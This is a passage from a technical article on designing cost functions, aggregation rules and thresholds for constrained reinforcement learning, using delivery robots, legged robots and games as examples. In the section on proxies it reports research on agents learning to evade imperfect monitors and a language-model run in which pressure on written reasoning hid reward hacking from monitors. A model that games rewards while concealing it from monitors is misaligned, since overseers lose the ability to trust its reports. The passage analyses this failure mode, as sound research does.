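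Here $\rho_k$ is a weighted average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of discounted time in which the agent shows the behaviour, which equals the sum of the occupancy measure over the state-action pairs where the indicator is 1. The constraint $J_{C_k} \le d_k$ is the same as $\rho_k \le d_k/Z$, so the designer can choose an acceptable rate and multiply it by $Z$ to get the threshold.

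With a discount factor of 0.99 and long episodes, $Z$ is about 100, so a rate of 1 per cent gives a threshold of about 1. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, $Z$ is 1,000 and the same rate gives a threshold of 10. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 is an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, so it allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5 per cent of steps. A designer who kept the limit of 25 but used a discount factor of 0.99 would allow a rate of 25 per cent.

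Even a discounted rate can be misleading. Roy and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in their main video game task, which gives the first ten steps of a long episode 65 per cent of the weight. A character could behave well for ten steps, then badly for a long time, and still have a low discounted rate. To avoid this, the researchers compared the threshold with an unweighted average over a batch of recent steps. The policy still trains on discounted predictions of future cost, which differ slightly from the average compared with the threshold.

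Roy and colleagues conclude that a designer can specify behaviour with little or no tuning of thresholds, provided that the constraint binds and training finds a feasible policy. If the constraint does not bind, the agent will perform the behaviour less often than the threshold allows. That is harmless when the constraint limits time spent on forbidden terrain, but it matters if the designer wanted a character to jump about 40 per cent of the time rather than at most 40 per cent.

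Indicators also work only if the behaviour can be detected. A video game's program tracks whether the character is standing on lava, and Roy and colleagues gave the character that information directly, along with 25 readings of the ground around it. A robot on a pavement has to infer from its sensors whether it has touched a person. Roy concedes in his thesis that an indicator may not conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour, though he found indicators expressive enough in practice. He also discusses the goal of playing a game "in an entertaining manner", which people disagree about and nobody can measure directly. An indicator for entertaining play would give its threshold a clear meaning as a rate, but the designer would still have to decide what counts as entertaining.

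### Reversing a cost and ending an episode

Designers often want to require a behaviour rather than limit it. If $I$ is the behaviour's indicator, they can replace it with $1 - I$, because the rates of a behaviour and its absence add up to 1. For example, Roy and colleagues require the character to look at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, which is the same as allowing it to look away at most 10 per cent of the time.

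Flipping the sign of an arbitrary cost changes the agent's incentives whenever its actions affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the character earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode, and the current multiplier on the marker requirement is 0.05. There is no discounting, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The character can walk to the goal in 20 steps, looking at the marker for 18 of them, or stand still and look at the marker until time runs out.

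If looking has a cost of −1, each step of looking earns a bonus of 0.05. Standing still then earns 5, and walking to the goal earns only $1 + 18 \times 0.05 = 1.9$. If not looking has a cost of 1 instead, standing still earns 0 and walking earns $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$. The two versions differ by 0.05 per step, which determines whether the character reaches its goal because episodes vary in length. If all episodes were equally long, this difference would not affect which behavior earns more.

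Roy and colleagues, following earlier work by Kostrikov and colleagues, point out the opposite problem with penalties, which is that the agent may try to end the episode early to stop accumulating them. They say that reversing an indicator doesn't affect this tendency, because the cost keeps the same sign. This is convenient, but the tendency remains. If a robot's episode ends when it falls into a canal, and it would otherwise incur an expected cost of 0.05 on each of the next 100 steps, falling in avoids a total expected cost of 5. The designer can remove this incentive by giving the fall a cost at least as large as the total for the steps it cuts short.

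Limiting the rate per step instead of the total creates a different loophole. A robot that does something unsafe in one step of a 50-step trip has a rate of 2 per cent. If it waits outside the customer's door for another 50 steps, the rate drops to 1 per cent, although the trip is no safer.

### Severity weights

An indicator cost function assigns the same cost to every incident, regardless of severity. Suppose one delivery policy scrapes walls ten times per thousand trips and another injures one pedestrian per thousand trips. If each incident has a cost of 1, the first policy averages 0.010 per trip and the second 0.001, so only the policy that injures pedestrians satisfies a limit of 0.005.

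The obvious repair is to count an injury as $w$ scrapes. At $w = 10$ the two policies have the same cost, and at any higher weight the policy that injures people is worse. But the designer now has to choose $w$, and the Lagrangian shows what kind of choice this is. With a single severity-weighted constraint, the agent trains on

$$R - \lambda\,\bigl(C_{\text{scrape}} + w\,C_{\text{injury}}\bigr).$$

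The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$, but the designer sets $w$, the relative weight of scrapes and injuries, before training, just as they would with fixed penalties. They can't find out whether they chose $w$ correctly by measuring the total cost.

If the cost function counts one injury as $w$ scrapes, the agent can trade injuries for scrapes at that rate. With $w = 100$ and a limit of 0.02 per trip, it may cause 20 scrapes per thousand trips and no injuries, or one injury per 5,000 trips and no scrapes. If the shortcuts that risk injuring people save more time than the ones that risk scraping walls, it will tend to use the allowance on injuries. A designer who chose the weight to express that injuries are much worse may be surprised that it also allows an injury in exchange for avoiding a hundred scrapes.

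Severity weights therefore bring back part of what constraints were meant to avoid, because the designer has to choose exchange rates among the harms. The designer still doesn't have to say how many deliveries a scrape is worth, because $\lambda$ determines that, and the specification still works if the reward is rescaled.

Leaving out the weights sets them all to 1, so the problem remains. Ray and colleagues' single indicator for all unsafe interactions has the further drawback that a robot already in a dangerous area incurs no extra cost for hitting a vase, because the indicator cannot exceed 1. Their software can add up the costs instead, which at least counts both, and it reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard.

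Separate limits on scrapes and injuries need no exchange rate. If the limits are 20 scrapes and 0.1 injuries per thousand trips, the agent cannot make up for exceeding one by staying further below the other. The drawback is that each kind of harm needs its own threshold, and training becomes harder with each added constraint. Roy's thesis gives a reason to accept this in serious cases. Some rules tolerate exceptions, such as being on time, while others are closer to absolute, such as not killing, and a weighted sum treats killing as equivalent to being very late. Weights are easier to defend when the harms already have a common unit. If the owner only cares about repair bills, adding them up in euros is correct.

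### Duration, rare events and unlisted hazards

A cost charged at every step depends on how long an event lasts as well as how often it happens. Kim and colleagues' robots choose an action 100 times a second, so at a cost of 1 per step, half a second of contact would cost 50, the same as 50 separate touches lasting one step each. If the engineers doubled the control frequency without changing the limit on the undiscounted total cost, they would halve the permitted contact time.

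The designer can instead assign a cost of 1 only when a contact begins. This requires the state to include whether the robot was already touching something, and it adds no cost for the rest of the contact. A robot that leans on a pedestrian for a minute then incurs the same cost as one that brushes past. Harm from noise or heat usually depends on duration, whereas harm from knocking people over depends on the number of events. Both may matter for contact with people, in which case one indicator is not enough.

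Rare events are also hard to constrain because a batch of steps may contain too few of them to estimate their rate. In Roy and colleagues' main task, the algorithm estimates each rate from 2,000 recent steps. With a 1 per cent limit on standing in lava, an agent exactly at the limit produces about 20 such steps, enough for a rough estimate. In their larger environment, the limit was 0.1 per cent and the batch had 5,000 steps, so an agent at the limit would produce about five. If an injury should happen at most once in a million steps, only about 0.2 per cent of 2,000-step batches would contain one, even with the agent exactly at the limit. Nearly every estimate would be zero, and the multiplier would stay at zero or fall. A single injury would then raise the estimate to 500 times the limit.

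The policy has the same shortage of information, because an indicator that is always 0 doesn't show which actions bring the agent closer to an injury. Designers can get more frequent signals from near misses, hard braking or distance to pedestrians. These costs are easier to learn from, but they don't measure the harm itself that the designer wanted to limit.

Hazards that nobody listed are the hardest case, because their cost is zero by default. For example, in the easier version of a Safety Gym task where a robot drives to a goal, hitting a vase incurs no cost, so the robot could knock it over in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. Lowering the threshold would not protect the vase and might endanger it, since a robot that has to stay further away from the listed hazards may drive through the vase instead.

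Listing what is allowed can help designers define a cost function. Kim and colleagues define each indicator by a set of desirable situations and assign a cost to everything outside it. For contact, the set contains only feet touching the ground, so a robot incurs a cost if its trunk touches the ground or two of its legs collide. The engineers did not have to think of each combination. The method works well here because the simulator reports every contact and the desirable ones are easy to describe. It does not prevent harm that the sensors do not register, such as frightening a dog, and an allowed set that is too narrow would forbid useful behaviour that nobody had thought of.

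### Costs on proxies

The number of near misses is a proxy, a quantity that the designer limits because it is easier to measure than the harm itself. A proxy becomes a problem when the agent can lower it without lowering the harm.

Suppose the delivery robot's incident sensor works well on the middle and slow routes but misses 60 per cent of the incidents on the fast route, which is noisy. The recorded rate on the fast route is 0.04 instead of 0.10. With a limit of 0.05, the constraint does not bind, the multiplier falls to zero, and the robot takes the fast route on every trip, so its real incident rate is twice the limit. The designer would normally detect a failed run by comparing the cost with the threshold, but here the recorded cost is below the threshold, so the check misses the failure.

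An agent whose behaviour affects what the sensor records can cause worse problems than the robot in this example, which did not have to do anything to the sensor. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when an agent is penalised only for violations that an imperfect monitor detects, further training can make it better at evading the monitor.

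Google came across a related effect in a language model. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that score well without properly doing the task. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run, not part of any production model, that trained a model directly on this reasoning, so that what it wrote there could affect its score.

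During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where grading no longer included the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

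The 61 per cent is the fall in hacking-related terms, and the number of openly acknowledged shortcuts may have fallen much less. If shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, every 100 at the start would have become 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and acknowledged ones falling only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, much of the fall in hacking-related terms came from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still acknowledged.

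That pressure was a penalty rather than a constraint with a threshold, so the run is not evidence about how Lagrangian training behaves. Still, there is little reason to expect a constraint on the same proxy to do better. If a designer limited how often the reasoning mentions shortcuts, the multiplier would rise until the mentions became rare enough, whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped writing about them. A constraint has the small advantage that the pressure eases once the proxy meets its threshold, but until then the pressure keeps growing and may exceed any penalty the designer would have chosen by hand.

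### What happened with legged robots

Kim and colleagues' work is a good test of cost design because the robots had to walk outside the simulator. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, and used 11 constraints for each controller. Six constraints used indicators, with three for joint angles, speeds and torques, and one each for contact, body posture and footstep timing. The other five limited averages, such as average sliding speed and foot height. The reward had only three terms, for following commands, saving motor effort and moving smoothly, while comparable projects had used 6 to 14.

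Many of the costs were easy to define because the permitted joint speeds and torques came straight from the files that describe each robot's hardware. Others took some judgement. For the two-legged Atlas, the team set the range of the hip joints by hand after watching online videos of the robot, and used training logs to set the limits on sliding and unwanted body movement. Using logs this way resembles the trial run that Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid, even though sliding and body movement were measured in familiar units.

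All seven simulated robots met every limit. Between robots, the engineers adjusted only one of the three reward weights and the limits that obviously depended on the body, such as a lower foot clearance for smaller robots. They also tested Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, on hiking and campus routes and recorded about 25 minutes of data. Sensors on the robot could directly check only the constraints on joint angles, speeds and torques. The costs for these were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all below their limits of 0.025.

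To compare the effort with ordinary reward design, Kim and colleagues worked through a simpler task in which a robot had to move forward at a metre per second. Trained on speed and motor effort alone, it bumped its body, slid its feet and did not trot. They then tried to fix these faults with penalties, and separately with constraints:

| | Rounds of tuning | Speed reward | Body contact | Sliding (m/s) | Mismatch with trot |
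|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

With penalties, the weight on body contact had to rise from 1 to 10,000 before the contact stopped. A weight of 10,000 on sliding then reduced the speed reward too much, so that weight went back to 1,000. Adding a penalty strong enough to produce a trot then increased sliding from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second. With constraints, each fault took a single round to fix. Enforcing the trot with a constraint also increased sliding, from 0.05 to 0.09 metres per second, but it stayed within the limit of 0.1.

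Nine rounds against three is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from one worked example by the team proposing the constrained method, and another engineer might have guessed the penalty weights sooner. The sliding result is more informative because the limit held while another requirement changed. The transfer to a heavier robot is stronger evidence still. Kim and colleagues tuned a controller with 12 reward terms for Raibo, then used the same settings to train Anymal C, which weighs about twice as much. Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its joints in unusual positions, because the size of the reward terms had changed with the body. The constrained version transferred well. On Raibo itself, the constrained controller at first followed commands less accurately than the 12-term controller, but it caught up after the team changed its reward formula and weights.

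The experiments also show that a limit in familiar units does not determine the result by itself. Kim and colleagues used a barrier method, which adds a penalty that rises more and more steeply as a cost approaches its limit. The limit on sliding was 0.2 metres per second in every run, but the average sliding speed was 0.07, 0.15 or 0.20 depending on how steep they made the barrier.

In their indicator for joint angles, each of the 12 joints adds one twelfth to the cost when it is out of range, so the limit of 0.025 applies to the average over all joints. One knee may therefore be out of range in 30 per cent of steps if the other 11 joints always stay in range. With an indicator that equals 1 whenever any joint is out of range, the same limit would allow that knee to be out of range in only 2.5 per cent of steps.

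## Choosing how costs are added up and averaged

A limit on an expected total cost involves averages over the steps of an episode, over episodes and over starting states. Costs can also be averaged within a single step, as they are over the legged robots' joints. The designer chooses which of these averages to accept by choosing an aggregation rule.

### Six rules for the same costs

Let $G$ be the total cost of an episode. The main rules are:

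| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Expected sum | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \le d$ |
| Long-run average | $\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\sum_{t<T} C(s_t,a_t)\bigr] \le d$ |
| Probability of any violation | $\Pr_\pi(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t) \le \delta$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\min_\eta\bigl\{\eta + \frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(0,\,G-\eta)]\bigr\} \le d$ |
| Budget never exceeded | $\Pr_\pi(G \le d) = 1$ |
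| Limit at every state | $\Pr_\pi(C(s_t,a_t) \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. The value of $\eta$ that minimises the expression is the cost at which an episode starts to count among the worst.

Suppose the delivery robot works for 1,000 steps a day and should keep out of a cycle lane. Three controllers each drive it in the lane for an average of 10 steps a day. Controller A does this for 10 steps every day, B for 100 steps on one day in ten, and C for all 1,000 steps on one day in a hundred.

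| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected steps in the lane per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-run share of steps | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of any intrusion in a day | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of days | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Most steps in one day | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

No limit on the expected sum or the long-run average can separate the three controllers. A limit on the chance of any intrusion favours C, which is the best controller if the owner loses that day's permit after a single intrusion. A limit on the worst days favours A, which is the best if the harm comes from blocking the lane for a long time. A limit that applies at every state and forbids the lane would exclude all three.

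Available software narrows the choice. Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty algorithms for the expected sum but only four for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. None of those four is in the shared software libraries they cover.

### From counts to probabilities

Designers often want a limit on the probability of any violation and have an algorithm for expected sums. Let $N$ be the number of violations in an episode of $n$ steps. Whenever there is any violation, $N$ is at least 1 and at most $n$, so

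$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; n\,\Pr(N \ge 1).$$

If the expected number of violations per episode is at most 0.1, the chance of any violation in an episode is at most 10 per cent. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected count. If 10 per cent of episodes contain 1,000 violations each and the rest contain none, the expected count is 100.

Wachi and colleagues call the undiscounted count limit a conservative approximation of the probability limit, because every policy that meets the first also meets the second. It is more conservative when violations cluster in the same episodes. If the robot stays in the cycle lane for 50 steps whenever it enters, a limit of 0.1 on the expected count allows it to enter in only 0.2 per cent of episodes, which is fifty times stricter than the designer wanted.

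The designer can remove this gap by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to any later ones. The expected sum then equals the probability of any violation, provided the state records whether a violation has already happened. But once the robot has entered the lane, this cost function doesn't penalize it for staying there.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a total budget into a limit on each step. If costs cannot be negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. An agent that must never exceed its budget can therefore include the remaining amount in its state and follow an ordinary step-by-step limit.

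For an expected sum, the corresponding limit at each step is the *expected* remaining budget. This depends on the policy, so the reduction is useful for proofs but doesn't let a designer set per-step thresholds in advance. Suppose the expected total cost over two steps may be at most 1. One policy incurs all of it at the first step and another at the second, and both are acceptable. Fixed limits that admit both policies must allow 1 at each step, which also admits a policy with an expected total of 2.

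### Discounting costs

Discounting gives late violations little weight, as in the video game task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 is weighted by $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so about 152 such violations count as much as one at the start.

The remaining budget shows how far this can go. With discounting, it follows the rule

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

so it grows by about 1 per cent at every step without a cost. An agent with a discounted budget of 1 that behaves safely for 459 steps can then be unsafe at every later step, forever, and still stay within the budget.

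Paternain and colleagues relate discounting to episodes of random length. The expected discounted sum of costs equals the expected undiscounted sum over an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. A discount factor of 0.99 would be correct for the delivery robot's costs if the robot had a 1 per cent chance of finishing its work at every step, but if its shift always lasts 1,000 steps, the same factor understates the costs incurred late in the shift.

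They also show what a discounted limit can guarantee about the probability of staying safe. Every step up to time $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$. If the discounted expected number of violations is at most $\delta\gamma^T$, the undiscounted expected number up to $T$ is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of any violation by then. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold can be at most about 0.037 to cover 100 steps and 0.00066 to cover 500. It shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so no positive threshold gives this guarantee for an unlimited time.

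### Probabilistic safety on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the link between counts and probabilities to real robots. They wanted the robot to remain in a safe set throughout an episode of $T+1$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their basic cost is

$$C(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe},\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe},\end{cases}$$

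and its expected sum must be at most zero. The amount subtracted at each step adds up to $\delta$ over the episode. Without discounting, the constraint therefore allows an expected $\delta$ unsafe steps, which limits the probability of any unsafe step to $\delta$. For the humanoid, $\delta$ was 0.1 and an episode had 500 steps, so an unsafe step cost 0.9998 and a safe one earned a credit of 0.0002.

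Mestres and colleagues found that constraining the probability directly, with a single yes-or-no result for each episode, tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was sparse. In training they also smoothed the cost above, so the credit shrinks towards zero near the edge of the safe set. A humanoid then starts to lose credit as its hips sink towards the minimum height, before it violates the limit. The guarantee still holds because the smoothed cost is never lower than the original.

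However, they also discounted costs by 0.99 because it worked better in practice. The upper bound on the probability of any violation then rises from $\delta$ to $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For a 500-step episode, $\kappa$ is about 30, so the bound on the humanoid's probability of a violation is about 3. This bound guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues point out that dividing the credit by $\kappa$ would restore the guarantee. For the humanoid, this would reduce the permitted rate from one unsafe step in 5,000 to about one in 150,000.

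The constraint actually used in training was probably closer to the undiscounted one. The algorithm collects segments of 24 or 32 steps from whatever point in the episode each simulated robot has reached, then averages the discounted future costs within them. A violation near the end of an episode therefore counts about as much as one near the beginning.

They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to targets while avoiding obstacles. In walking, the constrained policy had substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained one and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, where the hips had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground, the method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar reward, and beat CPO on both safety and reward. A fixed penalty did about as well with a suitable weight, but which weight was suitable depended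 heavily on the task. The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training.

These results are better evidence that the construction works as a training signal than that it guarantees safety. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theorems' assumptions, including the required number of training episodes, and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

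### Limiting the worst outcomes

When some cost is unavoidable, a designer may want to limit the probability that the total exceeds a level $\ell$ by requiring $\Pr(G > \ell) \le \varepsilon$. This limits the value at risk, which is the smallest level that the total exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The total can still exceed $\ell$ by any amount in the remaining episodes. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\ell = 50$, controller C meets the limit even though it spends the whole day in the cycle lane on 1 per cent of days, because those are the only days when it exceeds 50 steps there.

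CVaR is the average cost over those bad episodes, so it is never smaller than value at risk. A policy whose CVaR is at most $\ell$ therefore also meets the probability limit. Controller C has a CVaR of 200, so it fails the CVaR limit at $\ell = 50$.

Both quantities depend on rare episodes, so they are hard to estimate, just as rare injuries are. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that with $N$ episodes, the variance of the CVaR estimate divided by the square of the true CVaR scales as $1/(\varepsilon N)$. The same ratio for the yes-or-no estimate scales as $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the actual probability of exceeding the limit. Training therefore becomes noisier as the requirement becomes stricter.

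Their alternative uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, to which every episode contributes. Cantelli's inequality, a result that holds for any distribution with a finite variance, implies that $\Pr(G > \ell) \le \varepsilon$ whenever

$$\mu + \sqrt{\tfrac1\varepsilon - 1}\;\sigma \;\le\; \ell.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit. This requirement is stricter than the CVaR limit, which is stricter than the probability limit.

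Tangri and Calliess compared methods on three tasks with a 2 per cent limit and 30 random seeds each. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal involves driving around hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives the probability of exceeding the cost limit in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets:

| Task | No constraint | CPO, yes-or-no cost | CPO, CVaR | Cantelli |
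|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4% (1,321) | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| PointGoal | 51.2% (69.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| IcyLake | 30.8% (1.00) | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

The Cantelli method was the only one of the four with an average clearly below 2 per cent on every task, but it also always had the lowest reward. On EcoAnt, it earned 60 per cent less reward than the yes-or-no method and lowered the average from 3.0 per cent to 0.2, when 2 would have been enough. The CVaR method should also have met the limit if its estimates had been exact. Its 3.8 per cent on EcoAnt shows that training on estimates to meet one rule does not guarantee meeting another rule that the first implies.

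Assuming that total costs follow a normal distribution can also lead to underestimating how often they exceed the limit. On EcoAnt, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put the probability of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Averages over situations

Suppose the delivery robot serves ten districts equally often and may have an incident on at most 5 per cent of trips. It can meet that limit with no incidents in nine districts and a 50 per cent incident rate in the tenth, so a limit on the average may not protect residents of every district. The limit can instead apply to each district separately. Similarly, a limit for a language model can apply to the average across prompts or to each prompt.

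Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, give an example that shows what a limit in each situation can cost. A planner faces two equally likely contexts and may violate its operating limits 5 per cent of the time. It has three options:

| Plan | Reward | Violations in context A | Violations in context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
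| Cautious | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the 5 per cent limit applies to the average, the cautious plan is best in both contexts and earns 0.80. All its violations happen in context B. If each chosen plan must meet the limit in its own context, the planner has to defer in B, and the average reward falls to 0.55.

Much of this loss comes from ruling out randomisation. If the limit applied to the violation rate in each context rather than to each plan, the planner could choose at random between the cautious plan and deferral in B, and occasionally take the risky plan in A. It would then earn about 0.68.

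In a wargame simulator with five scenarios, Bagci and colleagues found that a method constraining the average could meet its 5 per cent budget while violating the limits at almost four times that rate in one scenario. Their own method, which applies the limit in each scenario, stayed within 5 per cent in all five and earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained methods. The per-scenario limit therefore reduced the reward less than in the two-context example.

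Setting a limit for every situation also requires more evidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a plan violates its limits at most 5 per cent of the time takes at least 59 trials, all without a violation. Showing this separately for ten districts takes at least 590. An agent that avoids anything it has not yet shown to be safe may never run those trials. Bagci and colleagues point out that such an agent can defer everywhere and have a perfect safety record, which looks the same as if no acceptable plan existed.

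### Consecutive violations

A sum also ignores whether violations are consecutive. A robot that overheats its motor for eight steps in a row may destroy it, while eight scattered steps may do no damage. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths around a forbidden area. Their total costs are similar, but the longest run of unsafe steps is 8 on one and 3 on the other. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer run more harmful and also less informative for the agent, because it explores the inside of the forbidden area instead of its edge.

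One proposed measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps, divides the longest unsafe run in each trajectory by the trajectory's length, takes the largest result in each batch, and averages these maxima over batches. Dividing by length makes trajectories comparable, but a run of 8 unsafe steps scores 0.16 in a 50-step trajectory and 0.08 in a 100-step one, even if it does the same damage.

Eckel and colleagues use the measure to evaluate training, not as a constraint. A designer who wanted to limit long runs could add a counter of consecutive unsafe steps to the state and charge a cost of 1 whenever the counter reaches, say, five. A constraint on the ordinary expected sum of costs would then limit the expected number of long runs. More generally, a designer can often move part of the aggregation rule into the cost function by adding information about past steps to the state.

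### Plans that look unacceptable later

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent reaches. Moshe Haviv pointed out in 1996 that this may not hold when expected costs are constrained. Suppose the delivery robot's route is icy on 10 per cent of days, and it plans to take a shortcut that has no risk on clear days and a 50 per cent chance of an incident on icy ones. The expected number of incidents meets the limit of 0.05. But on an icy morning, the robot would still take the shortcut at ten times the permitted risk, which its owner would probably not want.

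If the owner intervenes on those mornings, the robot no longer follows the plan whose reward looked best. Replanning can also increase the expected number of incidents. Suppose the owner replans at each of ten stages of a trip, each time allowing 0.05 expected incidents for the rest of the trip. The robot could use the whole allowance on the next stage every time, for a total of 0.5 expected incidents.

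Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the limit to hold from every point the agent might reach. For every history $h$ that has a positive probability and ends in state $s_t$, the expected future cost must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,C(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, h\right] \le \theta(s_t),$$

where the designer chooses a threshold $\theta$ for each state. With a threshold of 0.05 everywhere, the robot can take the shortcut on clear days but not on icy ones.

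The constraint applies only to future costs, so a robot that has just had an incident gets the same allowance as one that has had none. Gan and Mandal contrast this with *anytime* constraints, under which the cost accumulated so far must never exceed a budget.

The requirement can also be very strict, because it covers every possible history, however unlikely. If every way of continuing from an icy road exceeded the threshold, the robot could not enter any road with even a one-in-a-million chance of ice. The designer could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for icy states, but would have to think of them beforehand.

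Memoryless policies are also no longer enough to achieve the best return. In Gan and Mandal's example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and always moves to the same third state, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in one starting state and 1 elsewhere. A memoryless policy can never take the action, because doing so would exceed the threshold whenever the agent started in the state with threshold 0, so its return is 0. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the action only when the agent started in the other state, which gives an expected return of $\gamma/2$.

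Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, including when small constraint violations are allowed. Allowing memory makes the approximate problem easier. Their algorithm, *value-set iteration*, stores a set of pairs of future reward and future cost for each state. Each set starts out large enough to contain every possible pair. The algorithm then repeatedly removes pairs whose cost exceeds the state's threshold, and pairs that no choice of actions could produce from those remaining in the next states' sets. When the sets stop shrinking, it picks the highest-reward pair from the starting state's set.

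To follow the resulting policy, the agent stores its current target pair. At each step, it computes action probabilities and next-state targets that would produce that pair. These two numbers therefore summarise the whole history, however long it is.

To make the calculation finite, the algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision, but the grid can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, and permitted errors of 0.1 in both, the grid in the proof has about 160 billion points per state. Gan and Mandal's practical version searches only for the corners of each set, and they demonstrate it on a problem with four states and five actions. The method also requires known transition probabilities, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of costs. It shows that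 constraints on every history are computable in principle, but it does not yet offer a way to train robots.

### When the starting states change

In the earlier two-state example, changing the mix of starting states changed both a policy's cost and which policy was best. A policy's cost is the weighted average of its expected costs from each starting state, so a designer who knows those costs can calculate it for a new mix without further training. It is harder to find out how much reward the old policy gives up compared with the new best one.

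Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive three upper bounds on the best reward after such a change. The tightest in their tests uses duality. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the original mix, and let $W(s)$ be the best return from state $s$ when the agent pays a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. With one constraint and a new mix $\mu'$, the best constrained return is at most

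$$\sum_s \mu'(s)\,W(s) + \lambda d.$$

This is the earlier Lagrangian bound, evaluated at the old multiplier. The designer solves the original problem once and then needs only a weighted sum for each new mix. The second bound grows with the distance between the two mixes, and the third requires a separate solution for every starting state.

On 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states each, the median gap between the duality bound and the true best reward was at most 0.3 per cent, even for the most different mixes. The median gaps for the other two bounds reached 9 and 61 per cent.

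Tercan and Ozay also studied a pendulum that a motor must balance upright above water, with limits on its time under water and on a measure of motor effort. They computed the best policy for starts near the top, for starts near the bottom and for a uniform mix of starting states. They then tested each policy on 100 random mixes of starting states and counted how often it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best reward. The policy for starts near the top succeeded in 33 per cent of cases, the one for starts near the bottom in 1 per cent and the one for the uniform mix in 51 per cent. Estimating these rates with the duality bound gave 26, 1 and 51 per cent and took 0.03 seconds instead of about 16 minutes.

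The policy for upright starts usually failed by using too much torque. A pendulum that starts upright rarely falls, so using a lot of torque in the fallen positions adds almost nothing to the expected cost. The optimisation therefore did not discourage this, and the excess only mattered when the pendulum started somewhere else. The policy for starts near the bottom met the limits for a wider range of mixes, but it often used too little torque to come close to the best reward.

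## Choosing the threshold

The designer of the delivery robot has decided to count incidents and limit their expected number per trip. They still have to choose a limit of 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05. The problem is solvable with any of the three, so the designer needs a reason from outside the mathematics to prefer one.

### Where thresholds come from

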